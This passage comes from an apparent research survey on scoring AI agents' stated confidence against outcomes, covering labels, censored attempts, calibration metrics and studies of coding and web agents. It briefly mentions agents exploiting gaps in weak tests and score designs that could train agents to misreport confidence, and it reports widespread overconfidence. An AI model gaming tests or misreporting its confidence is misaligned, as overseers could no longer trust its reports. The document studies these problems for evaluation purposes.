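Fan and colleagues asked experts to label a step +1 if it was correct and advanced the task, 0 if it was reasonable but made little difference, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. Two experts labelled each attempt independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.767, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The experts could consult official solutions and labels from three language models. A separate group labelled 100 of the attempts without the models' labels and agreed with the original labels on 84% of steps. The 84% figure is probably the better guide to how closely a new team's labels would match the originals.

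The labels also depend on the rule for steps that follow an error. Fan and colleagues gave −1 to every later step that depended on a mistake, until the agent corrected the mistake or moved on to something unrelated. This rule would give −1 to every page of the website that GPT-5 built in the wrong folder, though all of them might otherwise get +1. Labels from two sources are comparable only if both follow the same rule.

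Language models are cheaper judges than experts but make more errors. Fan and colleagues tested 20 models available in early 2026. The best, a preview of Gemini 3 Flash with thinking switched on, matched the experts' labels on 81.6% of steps. It correctly identified the first error, or the absence of any, in 65.8% of attempts. GPT-5.2 with thinking scored 71.0% and 57.5% on the same two measures. Two models were examined more closely, and both gave +1 too readily and had the most trouble with steps that the experts had labelled 0. Labelling more steps would not remove this bias towards +1.

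A reference solution makes judging steps much easier. Mavi and colleagues had GPT-5 label steps and whole responses by comparing them with known answers, using datasets of school mathematics and conversations about a text. They checked 100 samples from each dataset by hand and found that more than 96% of the labels were right. But few agent tasks come with a known answer for every step.

Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, doubt even the human labels for mathematics. The people who judged steps for *Let's Verify Step by Step* had to agree with reference labels more than 75% of the time to qualify. Pisano and Navigli infer that up to 25% of the labels may be wrong, though a qualifying mark is a poor measure of the actual error rate. They instead use planning puzzles, such as pushing boxes to marked squares, where a program can compute the best solution from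 any position. They labelled almost a million steps this way without human judges.

Their labels are precise, but they are not success probabilities. An illegal move gets 0, while a legal move that makes the puzzle unsolvable gets 0.25. For an agent that can try again, the order should be reversed, because an illegal move leaves the puzzle unchanged, but no agent can succeed after a dead end.

### When the outcome label is wrong

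Copied outcomes and continuations both rely on a test or grader. If it passes a share a of bad results and rejects a share b of good ones, an attempt with success probability q passes with probability

q(1 − b) + (1 − q)a.

Suppose the test passes 10% of failed attempts (a = 0.10) and fails 5% of successful ones (b = 0.05). Attempts that truly succeed 10% of the time then pass 18.5% of the time, and those that succeed 90% of the time pass 86.5% of the time. An accurate forecaster would look too pessimistic about the first group and too optimistic about the second. Running more continuations does not correct this error, because the same faulty test grades all of them.

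Weak tests are a common cause of false passes. *AgentLens* found that 3.6% of passing attempts were partial repairs, and its reviewers may have missed others. Li and colleagues warn that training an agent against incomplete tests can teach it to exploit the gaps, in which case the share of false passes would grow during training.

Graders that compare an agent's answer with a reference also make mistakes. A program that compares text may reject "one half" when the reference is "0.5", and a language model may accept a wrong answer that resembles the right one. Even a small error rate matters when few answers are right. If 5 of 100 answers are right and the grader accepts 4% of the wrong ones, it adds about 4 false successes to the 5 real ones. A hand check should therefore sample passes and failures separately.

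An attempt can also reach the right outcome through wrong steps. Mavi and colleagues found such cases in school mathematics. In one, the agent assumed that two people were 5 and 15 years old, although the problem gave neither age. The answer was still right because it depended only on the sum of the ages. 1 is the correct label for every step of that attempt when the label is used to forecast success, but not when it is used to judge whether each step is correct. Continuations from the faulty step might well keep reaching the right answer, so they might not reveal the error.

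### Attempts that hit the step limit

Some attempts have no outcome because the agent runs out of steps. Raghu and colleagues ran Gemma 4 31B on WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent searches for a product that fits a request. They excluded 192 of the 500 attempts because the agent's output was too malformed for the program to parse. Of the remaining 308, 163 finished and 145 (47%) stopped at the 30-step limit.

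Dropping the 145 leaves only attempts that the agent could finish, which took 9.9 steps on average. Counting them as failures assumes that none would have succeeded with more time. Suppose that of 100 attempts, 30 succeed, 20 fail and 50 hit the limit, and that 12 of those 50 would have succeeded eventually. The success rate is 0.60 if the developer drops the 50, 0.30 if the developer counts them as failures and 0.42 if every attempt runs to its end. A forecaster that always predicts 0.42 looks too pessimistic when the 50 are dropped and too optimistic when they count as failures.

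On WebShop, the choice changed the scores of real forecasts. Raghu and colleagues used the log score, the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened, so scores closer to 0 are better. The agent's stated confidence, after a correction that lowered its average to 0.38, scored −0.816 on the finished attempts alone. Adding the 145 attempts as failures raised this to −0.657, because low forecasts score better when more attempts count as failures, even if the forecasts themselves are no better. A signal based on token probabilities averaged 0.70 after the same kind of correction, and its score fell from −2.53 to −4.59. When the score put most of its weight on early steps, stated confidence went from slightly better than a constant base-rate forecast to slightly worse.

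Whether these attempts count as failures depends first on which event the prompt specifies. If the event is success within 30 steps, their label is 0. If it is eventual success, as in these experiments, the outcome is unknown, or *censored* in statistical terms.

A cut-off is *non-informative* if the stopping itself is no evidence about the outcome. Raghu and colleagues state this as two conditions:

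- For a given task, the stopping rule does not depend on when the outcome would have become known.
- Once the prefix is known, the fact that the attempt stopped there adds nothing to what the prefix indicates about success.

A step limit fixed in advance plausibly meets both conditions. The attempts that reach it may still be harder than average, but that is already visible from their long prefixes. A monitor that halts attempts when they appear to be failing violates the first condition. Parse errors violate the second, because malformed output is itself a sign of trouble. Excluding the 192 parse errors gives cleaner statistics, but they cover only attempts that end in readable output. For anyone deploying the agent, an attempt that ends in unreadable output has failed and should be labeled 0.

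### Scoring a censored attempt

For finished attempts, Raghu and colleagues use a trajectory score, a weighted average of the scores of the forecasts at each step. For a censored attempt, they replace the missing outcome with q_Z, the success probability at the step where the attempt stopped. If S(F, 1) is the score of forecast F when the attempt succeeds and S(F, 0) its score when the attempt fails, each step of the censored attempt scores

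q_Z × S(F, 1) + (1 − q_Z) × S(F, 0).

The same q_Z serves for earlier steps because q_t is a martingale, so an accurate forecaster still gets the best expected score.

Suppose q_Z is 0.24. With the log score, a forecast of 0.40 scores −0.61 under this formula and −0.51 if the attempt counts as a failure. A forecast of 0.90 scores −1.78 under the formula and −2.30 if the attempt counts as a failure. Counting the attempt as a failure therefore scores low forecasts too high and high forecasts too low. In effect, it rewards the agent for estimating its chance of success within the limit, even though it was asked about eventual success.

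To estimate q_Z, Raghu and colleagues continued 100 attempts that had hit a seven-step limit on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several pages. They ran up to ten continuations of each attempt and kept the 87 attempts with at least five usable results. On average, 24% of the continuations succeeded. No continuations succeeded for 68% of the attempts, and more than half succeeded for 23%. Counting every attempt as a failure would therefore be about right for most of them but badly wrong for nearly a quarter.

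When these estimates replaced the zeros, the score of the corrected stated confidence fell from −0.469 to −0.574, while that of the uncorrected confidence rose from −1.925 to −1.287. Raghu and colleagues suggest that developers who cannot resume the attempts train a separate model to estimate q_Z. This model must be independent of the forecaster being tested, because otherwise the forecaster would help produce its own labels.

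## How to score confidence reports against outcomes

Once the outcomes of an agent's attempts are known, a developer can compare its confidence reports with them. The usual scores often rank reports differently because some measure calibration, some measure discrimination and some measure both. An invented set of 100 attempts shows how each score works.

### One hundred attempts with one report each

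Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts and, after each one, states the probability that it succeeded as 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4.

| Report | Attempts | Successes | Observed success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 12 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In total 36 attempts succeed, so the base rate is 0.36. The average report is 0.72, twice as high.

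*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts the reports into bins, takes the absolute gap between average report and success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the attempts. With one bin per report value,

ECE = 0.40 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.36.

This equals the difference between 0.72 and 0.36 because the agent is overconfident in every bin.

The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between report and outcome, so lower is better. A report of 0.9 has a squared gap of 0.01 if the attempt succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. The squared gaps in the three groups add up to 16.4, 14.8 and 4.0, so the Brier score is 35.2/100 = 0.352.

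The *log score* is the average natural logarithm of the probability that each report gave to the actual outcome. Higher is better, and 0 is perfect. A report of 0.9 scores −0.11 if the attempt succeeds and −2.30 if it fails, and the average over all 100 attempts is −0.98. The log score has no limit on the penalty for a single report, whereas the Brier score limits it to 1. On a failed attempt, a report of 0.99 scores −4.6 and a report of 1.00 scores minus infinity, which makes the average minus infinity whatever the other reports are. Evaluators therefore cap reports slightly below 1.

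*AUROC* ignores the size of the reports and uses only their order. The 36 successes and 64 failures form 2,304 pairs. The success has the higher report in 1,072 of them and ties in 800. Counting each tie as half,

AUROC = (1,072 + 400) / 2,304 = 0.64.

These numbers can be compared with two baseline forecasts. The first is 0.36 for every attempt. The second keeps the agent's three groups but replaces each report with the group's observed success rate, so 0.9 becomes 0.5, 0.7 becomes 0.3 and 0.4 becomes 0.2.

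| Forecaster | ECE | Brier | Log score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's reports | 0.36 | 0.352 | −0.98 | 0.64 |
| Always 0.36 | 0 | 0.2304 | −0.65 | 0.50 |
| Observed rates | 0 | 0.216 | −0.62 | 0.64 |

The constant forecaster has a perfect ECE even though it cannot tell attempts apart, a flaw of binned scores that Park and colleagues also point out. Its Brier score is also much better than the agent's. Replacing the reports with observed rates leaves AUROC at 0.64 because the order of the groups stays the same. The scores in the last row look somewhat better than they should, since the same 100 outcomes are used to set the new values and to score them.

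### The three parts of the Brier score

The Brier score is affected by both calibration and discrimination, and a standard decomposition separates them:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty
0.352 = 0.136 − 0.0144 + 0.2304.

Reliability is the average squared gap between each report and the success rate of its group. Here it is 0.40 × 0.16 + 0.40 × 0.16 + 0.20 × 0.04 = 0.136. Perfect calibration would make it 0. Resolution is the average squared gap between the groups' success rates and the base rate, so it grows as their success rates move further apart. Uncertainty is 0.36 × 0.64, the score of the constant forecaster, and depends only on the base rate.

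Miscalibration worsens the agent's score by 0.136, while its ability to tell successful attempts from failed ones improves the score by only 0.0144. Even after a perfect correction for miscalibration, its reports would beat the constant forecaster by just 6%. It is hard to tell from an AUROC of 0.64 that the gain is so small.

Brier scores from different task sets are not directly comparable, because the score's uncertainty term depends on the base rate. A forecaster that always predicts the base rate scores 0.25 where half the attempts succeed and 0.09 where 90% do. A Brier score of 0.15 would be good on the first set and bad on the second, so each Brier score should be reported with the base-rate forecaster's score on the same set.

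### Bins, small samples and cancelled errors

ECE also depends on how the evaluator chooses the bins. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that the number of bins, and whether they have equal width or equal size, can change which method scores best. Small samples also raise ECE, even for a perfectly calibrated agent. Suppose an agent reports 0.5 confidence and half of such attempts succeed in the long run. The observed success rate will still miss 0.5 by an average of 0.12 in a bin of 10 attempts and 0.04 in a bin of 100.

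When expected calibration error (ECE) is computed, errors in opposite directions cancel if they fall in the same bin. Pooling reports from all steps can therefore hide that an agent is underconfident early and overconfident late. Lin and colleagues found this pattern when they ran Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model from 2024, on 300 HotpotQA questions with a limit of six steps. At each step, the agent stated the probability that its final answer would be right. The pooled ECE was 0.125, but the average report was 0.166 below the success rate at step 1, rose relative to it at every step, and was 0.320 above it at step 6.

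Adding these gaps to the success rates gives an average report of about 0.49 at step 1 and 0.45 at step 6, so the reports barely changed. Over the same steps, the success rate of the attempts still running fell from 0.66 to 0.13, because the easy questions finished early. The agent became overconfident because it barely lowered its confidence over these steps.

A correction fitted to all steps together cut the pooled ECE to 0.028 but left an ECE of 0.260 at the worst step. Chance can inflate the worst-step figure. When Lin and colleagues simulated a forecaster that was perfectly calibrated at every step, with the same numbers of attempts, its worst-step ECE was typically 2.2 times its pooled ECE. They recommend reporting the signed gap at each step (the average reported confidence minus the success rate) because it shows the direction of the error and needs fewer attempts than a binned score.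 Only 15 attempts reached step 6, so the 0.320 is a rough estimate, but the rise from early to late steps appeared in all 5,000 of their resamples.

### A proper score for the whole trajectory

A trajectory contains many reports about one outcome, and a proper scoring rule can score each of them. In May 2026, Raghu and colleagues introduced the *Trajectory Proper Score* (TPS), a weighted sum of these scores:

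TPS = w_1 S(F_1, Y) + w_2 S(F_2, Y) + … + w_T S(F_T, Y).

F_t is the report at step t, Y is the final outcome, and S is a proper scoring rule where higher is better, such as the log score or the negative squared error. The weights w_t are positive and sum to 1. An attempt cut off by a step limit is censored and needs the adjusted score.

By default, Raghu and colleagues give early steps more weight, because a false report there can still affect what the agent does next:

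w_t = 2(T − t + 1) / (T(T + 1)).

In the shop repair, T is 5 and the weights are 5/15, 4/15, 3/15, 2/15 and 1/15. The agent reported 0.60, 0.70, 0.85, 0.95 and 0.95, and the attempt failed, so the log scores are −0.92, −1.20, −1.90, −3.00 and −3.00. The weighted sum is −1.61. Equal weights would lower it to −2.00, because the agent was most overconfident at the end.

The best way to score well is to report the true success probability at every step. To see why, take one step at which the prefix has success probability q. If the agent reports F, its expected squared error is

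q(1 − F)² + (1 − q)F² = q(1 − q) + (F − q)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is 0 only when F equals q. For the log score, the expected value is q ln F + (1 − q) ln(1 − F), which rises until F reaches q and then falls. TPS adds up such terms with positive weights, so a false report at any step lowers the expected total, and no report at another step can make up for the loss. This holds even though the steps share one outcome, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

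The argument does require weights that are independent of how the attempt turns out, and an attempt's final length often isn't. Suppose q is 0.5 at step 1, successful attempts take 3 steps and failed ones take 9. The formula gives the first report a weight of 0.5 in a success but only 0.2 in a failure. The report with the best expected score is then

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.71

instead of the true 0.5. Equal weights of 1/T have the same defect, although they are right for comparing the average report with the share of attempts that succeed. Raghu and colleagues prove their theorem for a fixed length, yet in their experiments they compute the weights from each attempt's own length. Weights that depend only on the step number avoid the problem. One way to get them is to put the step budget in place of T, in which case the weights of a short attempt add up to less than 1.

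### What scores of a single summary can miss

Many evaluations first reduce the confidence reports from an attempt to one number, such as the last report or the average, and then apply ECE or the Brier score. Raghu and colleagues prove with small examples that false reports can score as well as true ones this way, or better.

ECE fails even when there is only one step, because a constant report can get the same score as the true success probabilities. If half of all prefixes have a success probability of 0.2 and the other half 0.8, always reporting 0.5 gives an ECE of 0, and so does reporting the true probabilities. The Brier score separates them, at 0.25 for the constant reports and 0.16 for the true ones.

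A score based only on the last report is best when that report is honest, but the agent can say anything in earlier reports without affecting the score. The score therefore ignores every report that a developer could use to stop failing attempts early.

When the average of an agent's step-level reports is scored, true reports can score worse than exaggerated ones. Suppose the success probability is 0.5 at step 1 and moves to 0.7 or 0.3 with equal probability at step 2. True reports average 0.6 or 0.4, but the best final forecasts are 0.7 and 0.3. An agent that exaggerates at step 2 by reporting 0.9 or 0.1 gets averages of 0.7 and 0.3, which improves its expected Brier score by 0.01. If the minimum is scored instead, the agent can report 1.0 at step 1 so that the minimum always equals its true report at step 2. Training an agent on either score could teach it to misreport.

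### A change that AUROC barely registers

Raghu and colleagues compared the scores on Tau2-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations in which the agent uses tools. They ran Gemma 4 31B and scored the 201 attempts that ended with a clear result. The agent succeeded in 44.3% of them, but most of its confidence reports were close to 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. A correction fitted on half of the attempts lowered those values to 0.33, 0.34 and 0.47 in the other half.

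| Reports | TPS, log version | TPS, Brier version | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −6.35 | −0.543 | 0.623 |
| Corrected | −0.68 | −0.243 | 0.611 |
| Always the base rate | −0.69 | −0.247 | 0.500 |

The log version improved by 5.67 nats (natural-log units), while AUROC changed by about 0.01. On a geometric average, the corrected reports gave the actual outcome about 290 times as much probability as the uncorrected ones. AUROC changed only because the two halves received slightly different corrections, which reordered a few attempts.

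The size of the improvement depends heavily on how Raghu and colleagues capped the reports. They treated 1.00 as 0.999999, so a report of 1.00 on a failed attempt scored −13.8. With a cap of 0.99, it would have scored −4.6, and the gap between the first two rows would have been far smaller. The Brier version isn't sensitive to the cap in this way, and it also shows that the uncorrected reports were much worse than a constant and the corrected ones barely better.

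To check that the contrast did not depend on this particular correction, Raghu and colleagues changed the scale of the reports but kept the ranking of the attempts fixed. One change replaced each report F with 0.4 + 0.2F, without using any outcomes. They compared five scales, including the original. AUROC was the same for all five because it depends only on the ranking, but the log scores differed by up to 5.7 nats.

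### Why a pooled AUROC can mislead

AUROC has a different weakness. If an evaluator pools the steps of many attempts and compares every report from a successful attempt with every report from a failed one, a high AUROC may have little to do with whether the agent can tell that an attempt is going wrong.

Differences in task difficulty are one source of inflation in pooled AUROC. Suppose an agent attempts an easy task ten times and succeeds nine times, then attempts a hard task ten times and succeeds once. It reports a confidence of 0.9 for every easy attempt and 0.1 for every hard one. Its pooled AUROC is 0.90, but its reports are identical for all attempts at the same task, so they can't be used to predict which of those attempts will fail.

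Step position also inflates AUROC, because failing attempts often run longer. For example, a 5-step success and a 30-step failure give 150 pairs of one step from each. If the score falls by one at each step, whatever the agent has seen, the successful attempt's step scores higher in 135 pairs and ties in 5, for an AUROC of 0.92. An agent whose confidence drops steadily as it works would get the same AUROC even if it never recognised a mistake.

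Hathidara's study, which trains agents to state their confidence better, uses four versions of AUROC to separate these effects. *Pooled AUROC* compares any report from a successful attempt with any report from a failed one. *Between-task AUROC* first replaces each report with the average report for its task, so only differences between tasks affect the score. *Within-task AUROC* compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, then averages the results over tasks, which removes the effect of task difficulty. *Depth-matched within-task AUROC* compares only reports from the same task and step number, which also removes the effect of position.

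Hathidara adds a baseline that uses only the step number, scoring step t as −t. The values below are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before any confidence training, on 128 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. They use the reports from all steps.

| Version | What can raise it | Agent's reports | Step number alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Difficulty, position, signs of success or failure | 0.740 | 0.817 |
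| Between-task | Difficulty | 0.884 | – |
| Within-task | Position, signs of success or failure | 0.651 | 0.750 |
| Depth-matched | Signs of success or failure | 0.633 | 0.500 |

Counting steps scores higher than the confidence reports' pooled 0.740. The depth-matched score of 0.633 (95% interval 0.565 to 0.715) is the best evidence here that the agent can to some extent recognise how an attempt is going.

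Scoring only the first few steps, which almost every attempt reaches, also limits the effect of position. Over the first three steps, the step-number baseline fell to chance, at 0.499. The agent's AUROC was 0.689 pooled, 0.825 between tasks and 0.606 within tasks. The larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had a similar between-task AUROC of 0.830, but its within-task AUROC was 0.456, no better than chance. Both agents' early confidence reports mostly reflected how easy the task was.

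Between-task AUROC is relevant to deciding which tasks to give the agent and which to give a person. Developers need the within-task versions to choose the best of several attempts at one task, or to decide whether to restart an attempt that is going badly. The within-task versions can only use tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed, which left 20 of the 128 tasks in Hathidara's early-step comparison for the 7B model.

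The step number can also serve as a baseline for probability scores. Lin and colleagues fitted a simple model to predict success on HotpotQA from the step number alone and tested it on held-out attempts. Its Brier score was better than that of the agent's stated probabilities (0.228 against 0.251), but its AUROC was slightly worse (0.562 against 0.591). Anyone watching an agent can count its steps, so stated confidence is useful only if it adds information beyond the step count.

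### Error bars that resample tasks

Repeated attempts at a task should stay together when computing error bars, just as they should when splitting the data. With 128 tasks, a developer draws 128 tasks at random, allowing repeats, keeps every attempt and step from each drawn task, and recomputes the score. After repeating this a few thousand times, the developer takes the middle 95% of the scores as the interval.

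To compare two sets of reports on the same tasks, the developer should compute both scores in each draw and record the difference. A draw with many hard tasks affects both scores, so the difference is often more stable than either score. Overlapping intervals for the separate scores do not prove that the two sets are equally good.

Any correction fitted to the data must be refitted in each draw. When Lin and colleagues kept the original fit, the interval for their corrected ECE ran from 0.018 to 0.076. Refitting in each draw widened it to 0.017 to 0.133, so most of the uncertainty about the corrected reports came from the correction.

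Resampling does not account for choices the evaluator made after seeing the results. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), which also resamples by task, tested many ways of combining scores from several steps into one. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom support tasks, one score drawn from the model's internals had an AUROC of 0.725 when averaged over steps. Combining the same step scores in a different way gave an AUROC of 0.228, so successes usually ranked below failures. If a developer tries dozens of combinations and publishes only the best, the reported interval will be too optimistic. Choosing the combination on one set of tasks and testing it on another avoids this.

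### A check that needs no outcomes

Some problems in confidence reports are visible before anyone knows how the attempts ended. If the reports at step 1 are calibrated, their average equals the success rate of those attempts. The same holds for the reports at step 5. If both averages cover the same attempts, they must equal the same success rate, so

average report at step 1 = average report at step 5,

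apart from sampling error. Suppose the average over 200 attempts rises from 0.60 to 0.75. The success rate of those attempts cannot be both 0.60 and 0.75, so the reports are miscalibrated at one of the steps at least, and the developer knows this without grading a single attempt.

The two averages have to cover the same attempts, including those that end before step 5. Dropping the attempts that end early would leave mostly hard tasks, where even perfect reports should average lower. A simple remedy is to ask for one more report when an attempt ends and use it for the later steps. If the final result is already known, its value of 0 or 1 can replace that last report.

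A stronger version of the check asks whether the current report predicts the next change. The success probability q_t is a martingale, so its expected change is 0 whatever its current value. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn this into a regression:

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × earlier belief + error.

For a reasoner that uses its evidence properly, β₁ is 0. A positive β₁ means that high beliefs tend to rise further and low beliefs tend to fall further, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. A negative β₁ means that high beliefs tend to fall and low beliefs tend to rise. The regression can reveal problems that the average doesn't. Suppose an agent gives well-informed reports at step 1 but reports 0.36, the base rate, for every attempt at step 2. Its average report stays the same and its reports are calibrated at both steps, but β₁ is −1 because the agent has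 discarded the information behind its step 1 reports.

He and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o on forecasting questions, debates about values and decisions on academic papers. They used a second model to rate how strongly each text expressed a belief. β₁ was often positive, and where the true answers were known, higher values were associated with less accurate beliefs. Most of the belief changes came from reasoning or debate, so agents that receive new tool results at every step might behave differently.

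The regression is sensitive to random noise in the reports. If an agent happens to state a number that is too high, its next number will probably be lower, even if nothing has changed. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which examined models choosing chemical and biological candidates to test, derives the size of this bias. For a perfectly rational agent, the regression gives

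β₁ = −(variance of the noise) / (variance of true beliefs + variance of the noise).

If true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the noise has one of 0.1, β₁ is −0.2, and a faultless agent appears to overreact. The proposed correction uses the report from one step earlier, b_(t−1), whose noise is unrelated to the noise in the two reports that make up the change:

corrected β₁ = Cov(b_(t+1) − b_t, b_(t−1)) / Cov(b_t, b_(t−1)).

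In 300 simulated runs of an ideal reasoner with noisy reports, the uncorrected slope was −0.035 and the corrected slope was 0.002, with an interval that included 0. Comparing averages needs no such correction if the noise makes reports too high as often as too low. This is less likely to hold near 0 and 1, where errors can go mostly one way.

The same work applies a test of how far beliefs move. For a single probability that is a martingale, the squared changes should add up, on average, to the uncertainty the agent has resolved:

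expected sum of (F_(t+1) − F_t)² = F_1(1 − F_1) − expected value of F_T(1 − F_T).

If an agent's confidence starts at 0.5 and ends at 0 or 1, the squared changes between its reports should add up to 0.25 on average. Six swings between 0.3 and 0.8 add up to 1.5, far more than the evidence can justify. Noise in the reports also inflates the sum. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 0.02 per change, or 0.60 over 30 changes, so using this test on a long attempt requires an estimate of the noise.

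Reports can pass these checks without being calibrated. An agent that reports 0.72 at every step never drifts, even if only 36% of its attempts succeed. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) found that training a model to remove drift did not steadily improve its calibration. A drift check is therefore an easy way to find faulty reports in unlabelled attempts, but approving reports for use still requires outcomes.

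### Checkpoints at a percentage of the final length

Attempts differ in length, so some evaluators line them up by percentage of final length. *Last Step Matters* takes reports at every 10% of each web-research attempt, from 0% to 100%, using only attempts with at least 11 steps. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85 at the end, but no signal in the main comparison exceeded 0.60 at the halfway point. Percentages of final length are useful for describing finished attempts, but while an agent is working, nobody knows whether step 10 is halfway through a 20-step attempt or a quarter of the way through a 40-step one.

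Averaging reports by percentage of attempt length can also make perfect reports appear to drift. Suppose every attempt has a success probability of 0.5 at step 1. At step 2, half of the attempts succeed and end, while the rest hit a dead end and continue to step 10 with a success probability of 0. If finished attempts keep their final value of 1, the true average is 0.5 at every fixed step. At the halfway point, however, the short attempts are at step 1 with a probability of 0.5 and the long ones are at step 5 with a probability of 0, so the average is 0.25. At 100%, it is back to 0.5. The average appears to drift because the step chosen for each attempt depends on its final length, which depends on what happened later.

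In this example, the halfway AUROC would be 1, although nobody could have told the attempts apart at step 1. This distortion can raise or lower the AUROC, so it does not by itself explain the weak halfway results in *Last Step Matters*. But because of it, a monitor won't necessarily achieve the same AUROC at any given step of a live attempt.

In Lin and colleagues' HotpotQA data, grouping reports by percentage of final length instead of step number changed the conclusion. The agent was underconfident at step 1 but appeared overconfident in the first quarter of final length. Of the 300 attempts, 201 had exactly three steps, so their first report came a third of the way through. The first quarter therefore contained only longer attempts, most of which failed. Of the three-step attempts, 77.1% succeeded, against 13.3% of those that reached the six-step limit. Final length was so informative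 that a simple model given the length and the percentage completed had the best Brier score in the comparison, 0.204.

Fixed step numbers, or fixed fractions of the step budget, avoid this problem because both are known while the agent is working. Fewer attempts are still running at later steps, so each result should include that number.

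## What outcome checks have found in working agents

Four studies published between December 2025 and August 2026 compared agents' stated confidence with their results. Two studied software repair, one studied web research, and one studied how the choice of tool affects confidence. In almost every test, the agents' stated confidence was far higher than their success rate. The findings differ on whether confidence rises or falls during an attempt, and on how well it distinguishes attempts that will succeed from those that will fail.

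### Confidence after every tool call

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked agents to fix 499 of the 500 real software issues in SWE-Bench Verified, which has tests that check each fix. They left out one issue because of a technical problem. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls, a limit that rarely mattered. After every call, they told the agent how many calls it had used and asked how likely it was to resolve the issue with the calls it had left. Once the agent had submitted its fix, they asked how likely the fix was to work. They stressed calibration in the instructions and told the agent it would be judged on its estimates, not its fixes.

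Five of the ten models came from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, counting GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning as two models. All ten overestimated their success. Barkan and colleagues had expected the forecasts to improve as the agents learned more about each task, but most did not. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model at the task, became much less overconfident.

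In GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning, confidence after submission separated successes from failures significantly better than confidence after the first call. In the Sonnet models, AUROC, which measures this separation, rose over the early calls and later fell below its starting value. It rose because their confidence grew quickly on tasks they went on to solve, and fell as their confidence on failing attempts slowly caught up. Several of these models ranked attempts much better again when the last message asked them to review the finished repair.

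Four of the ten were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they act: o1, GPT-5.1 on medium effort, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5 with a budget of 4,096 reasoning tokens. They did no better than the other models, and sometimes worse, on both overconfidence and ranking, although Barkan and colleagues had expected them to forecast better.

The rise in the Sonnet models' confidence is evidence of miscalibration even without the test results. Barkan and colleagues carried the last estimate forward when an attempt ended early, so the averages after call 5 and call 50 cover the same 499 tasks. If the reports were calibrated, the two averages would match.

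The AUROC values are harder to interpret because each model attempted each task once, so its successes and failures come from different tasks. An agent could score well above chance just by recognising which issues are hard, as the small agents in Hathidara's early-step tests mostly did.

### Learning from earlier failures

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether failure teaches a model to lower its confidence. The model played a contractor who received nine offers in a row, each for a short Python task. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. For each offer, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. Earlier offers, solutions and results stayed in its context. The model could solve half of the tasks, so on average it would earn nothing by accepting every offer and 50 cents per offer by accepting only the tasks it could solve.

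Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, accepting about half of the offers by the fifth one, and so made more money. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. After eight offers, every model still estimated its average chance of success at above 50%, although the instructions said that past failures were a sign of overconfidence.

The models that earned more did so mainly by accepting fewer offers, and their AUROC improved only slightly. Suppose a model accepts all the tasks it can solve and 90% of those it cannot. It earns 0.5 × 1.00 − 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.05 dollars per offer. If it raises its threshold and accepts 80% of the tasks it can solve and 30% of those it cannot, it earns 0.5 × 0.80 − 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.25 dollars per offer, even if it ranks the tasks as before.

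The models' decisions closely followed their stated confidence. For a given level of past profit, a single confidence threshold predicted almost every decision. Wang and colleagues found much less agreement between confidence and action, but they varied the penalty for a wrong answer, while the contractor's stakes never changed. The contractor also wrote its estimate and its decision on the same line, which makes it easy for the two to match.

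Each contract task took one reply, and Barkan and colleagues switched reasoning off. The result therefore concerns learning from one task to the next. An agent may respond differently to failed steps within a long repair.

### Before, during and after a repair

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (February 2026) tested agents on harder repairs. It used 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical repair changes about 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded on 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 on 27% and Gemini 3 Pro on 22%.

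A second agent, built on the same model, gave the confidence reports. It could read the code but not change it. Before the work began, it saw the issue and the code. During the work, it read the record of the attempt after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it read the finished patch (the set of code changes). One variant of this last check prompted it to look for bugs first.

| Model (success rate) | Measure | Before | 25% | 50% | 75% | After | After, looking for bugs |
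|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (0.35) | Average estimate | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| | AUROC | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| | ECE | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (0.22) | Average estimate | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| | AUROC | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| | ECE | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
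| Claude Opus 4.5 (0.27) | Average estimate | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| | AUROC | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| | ECE | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

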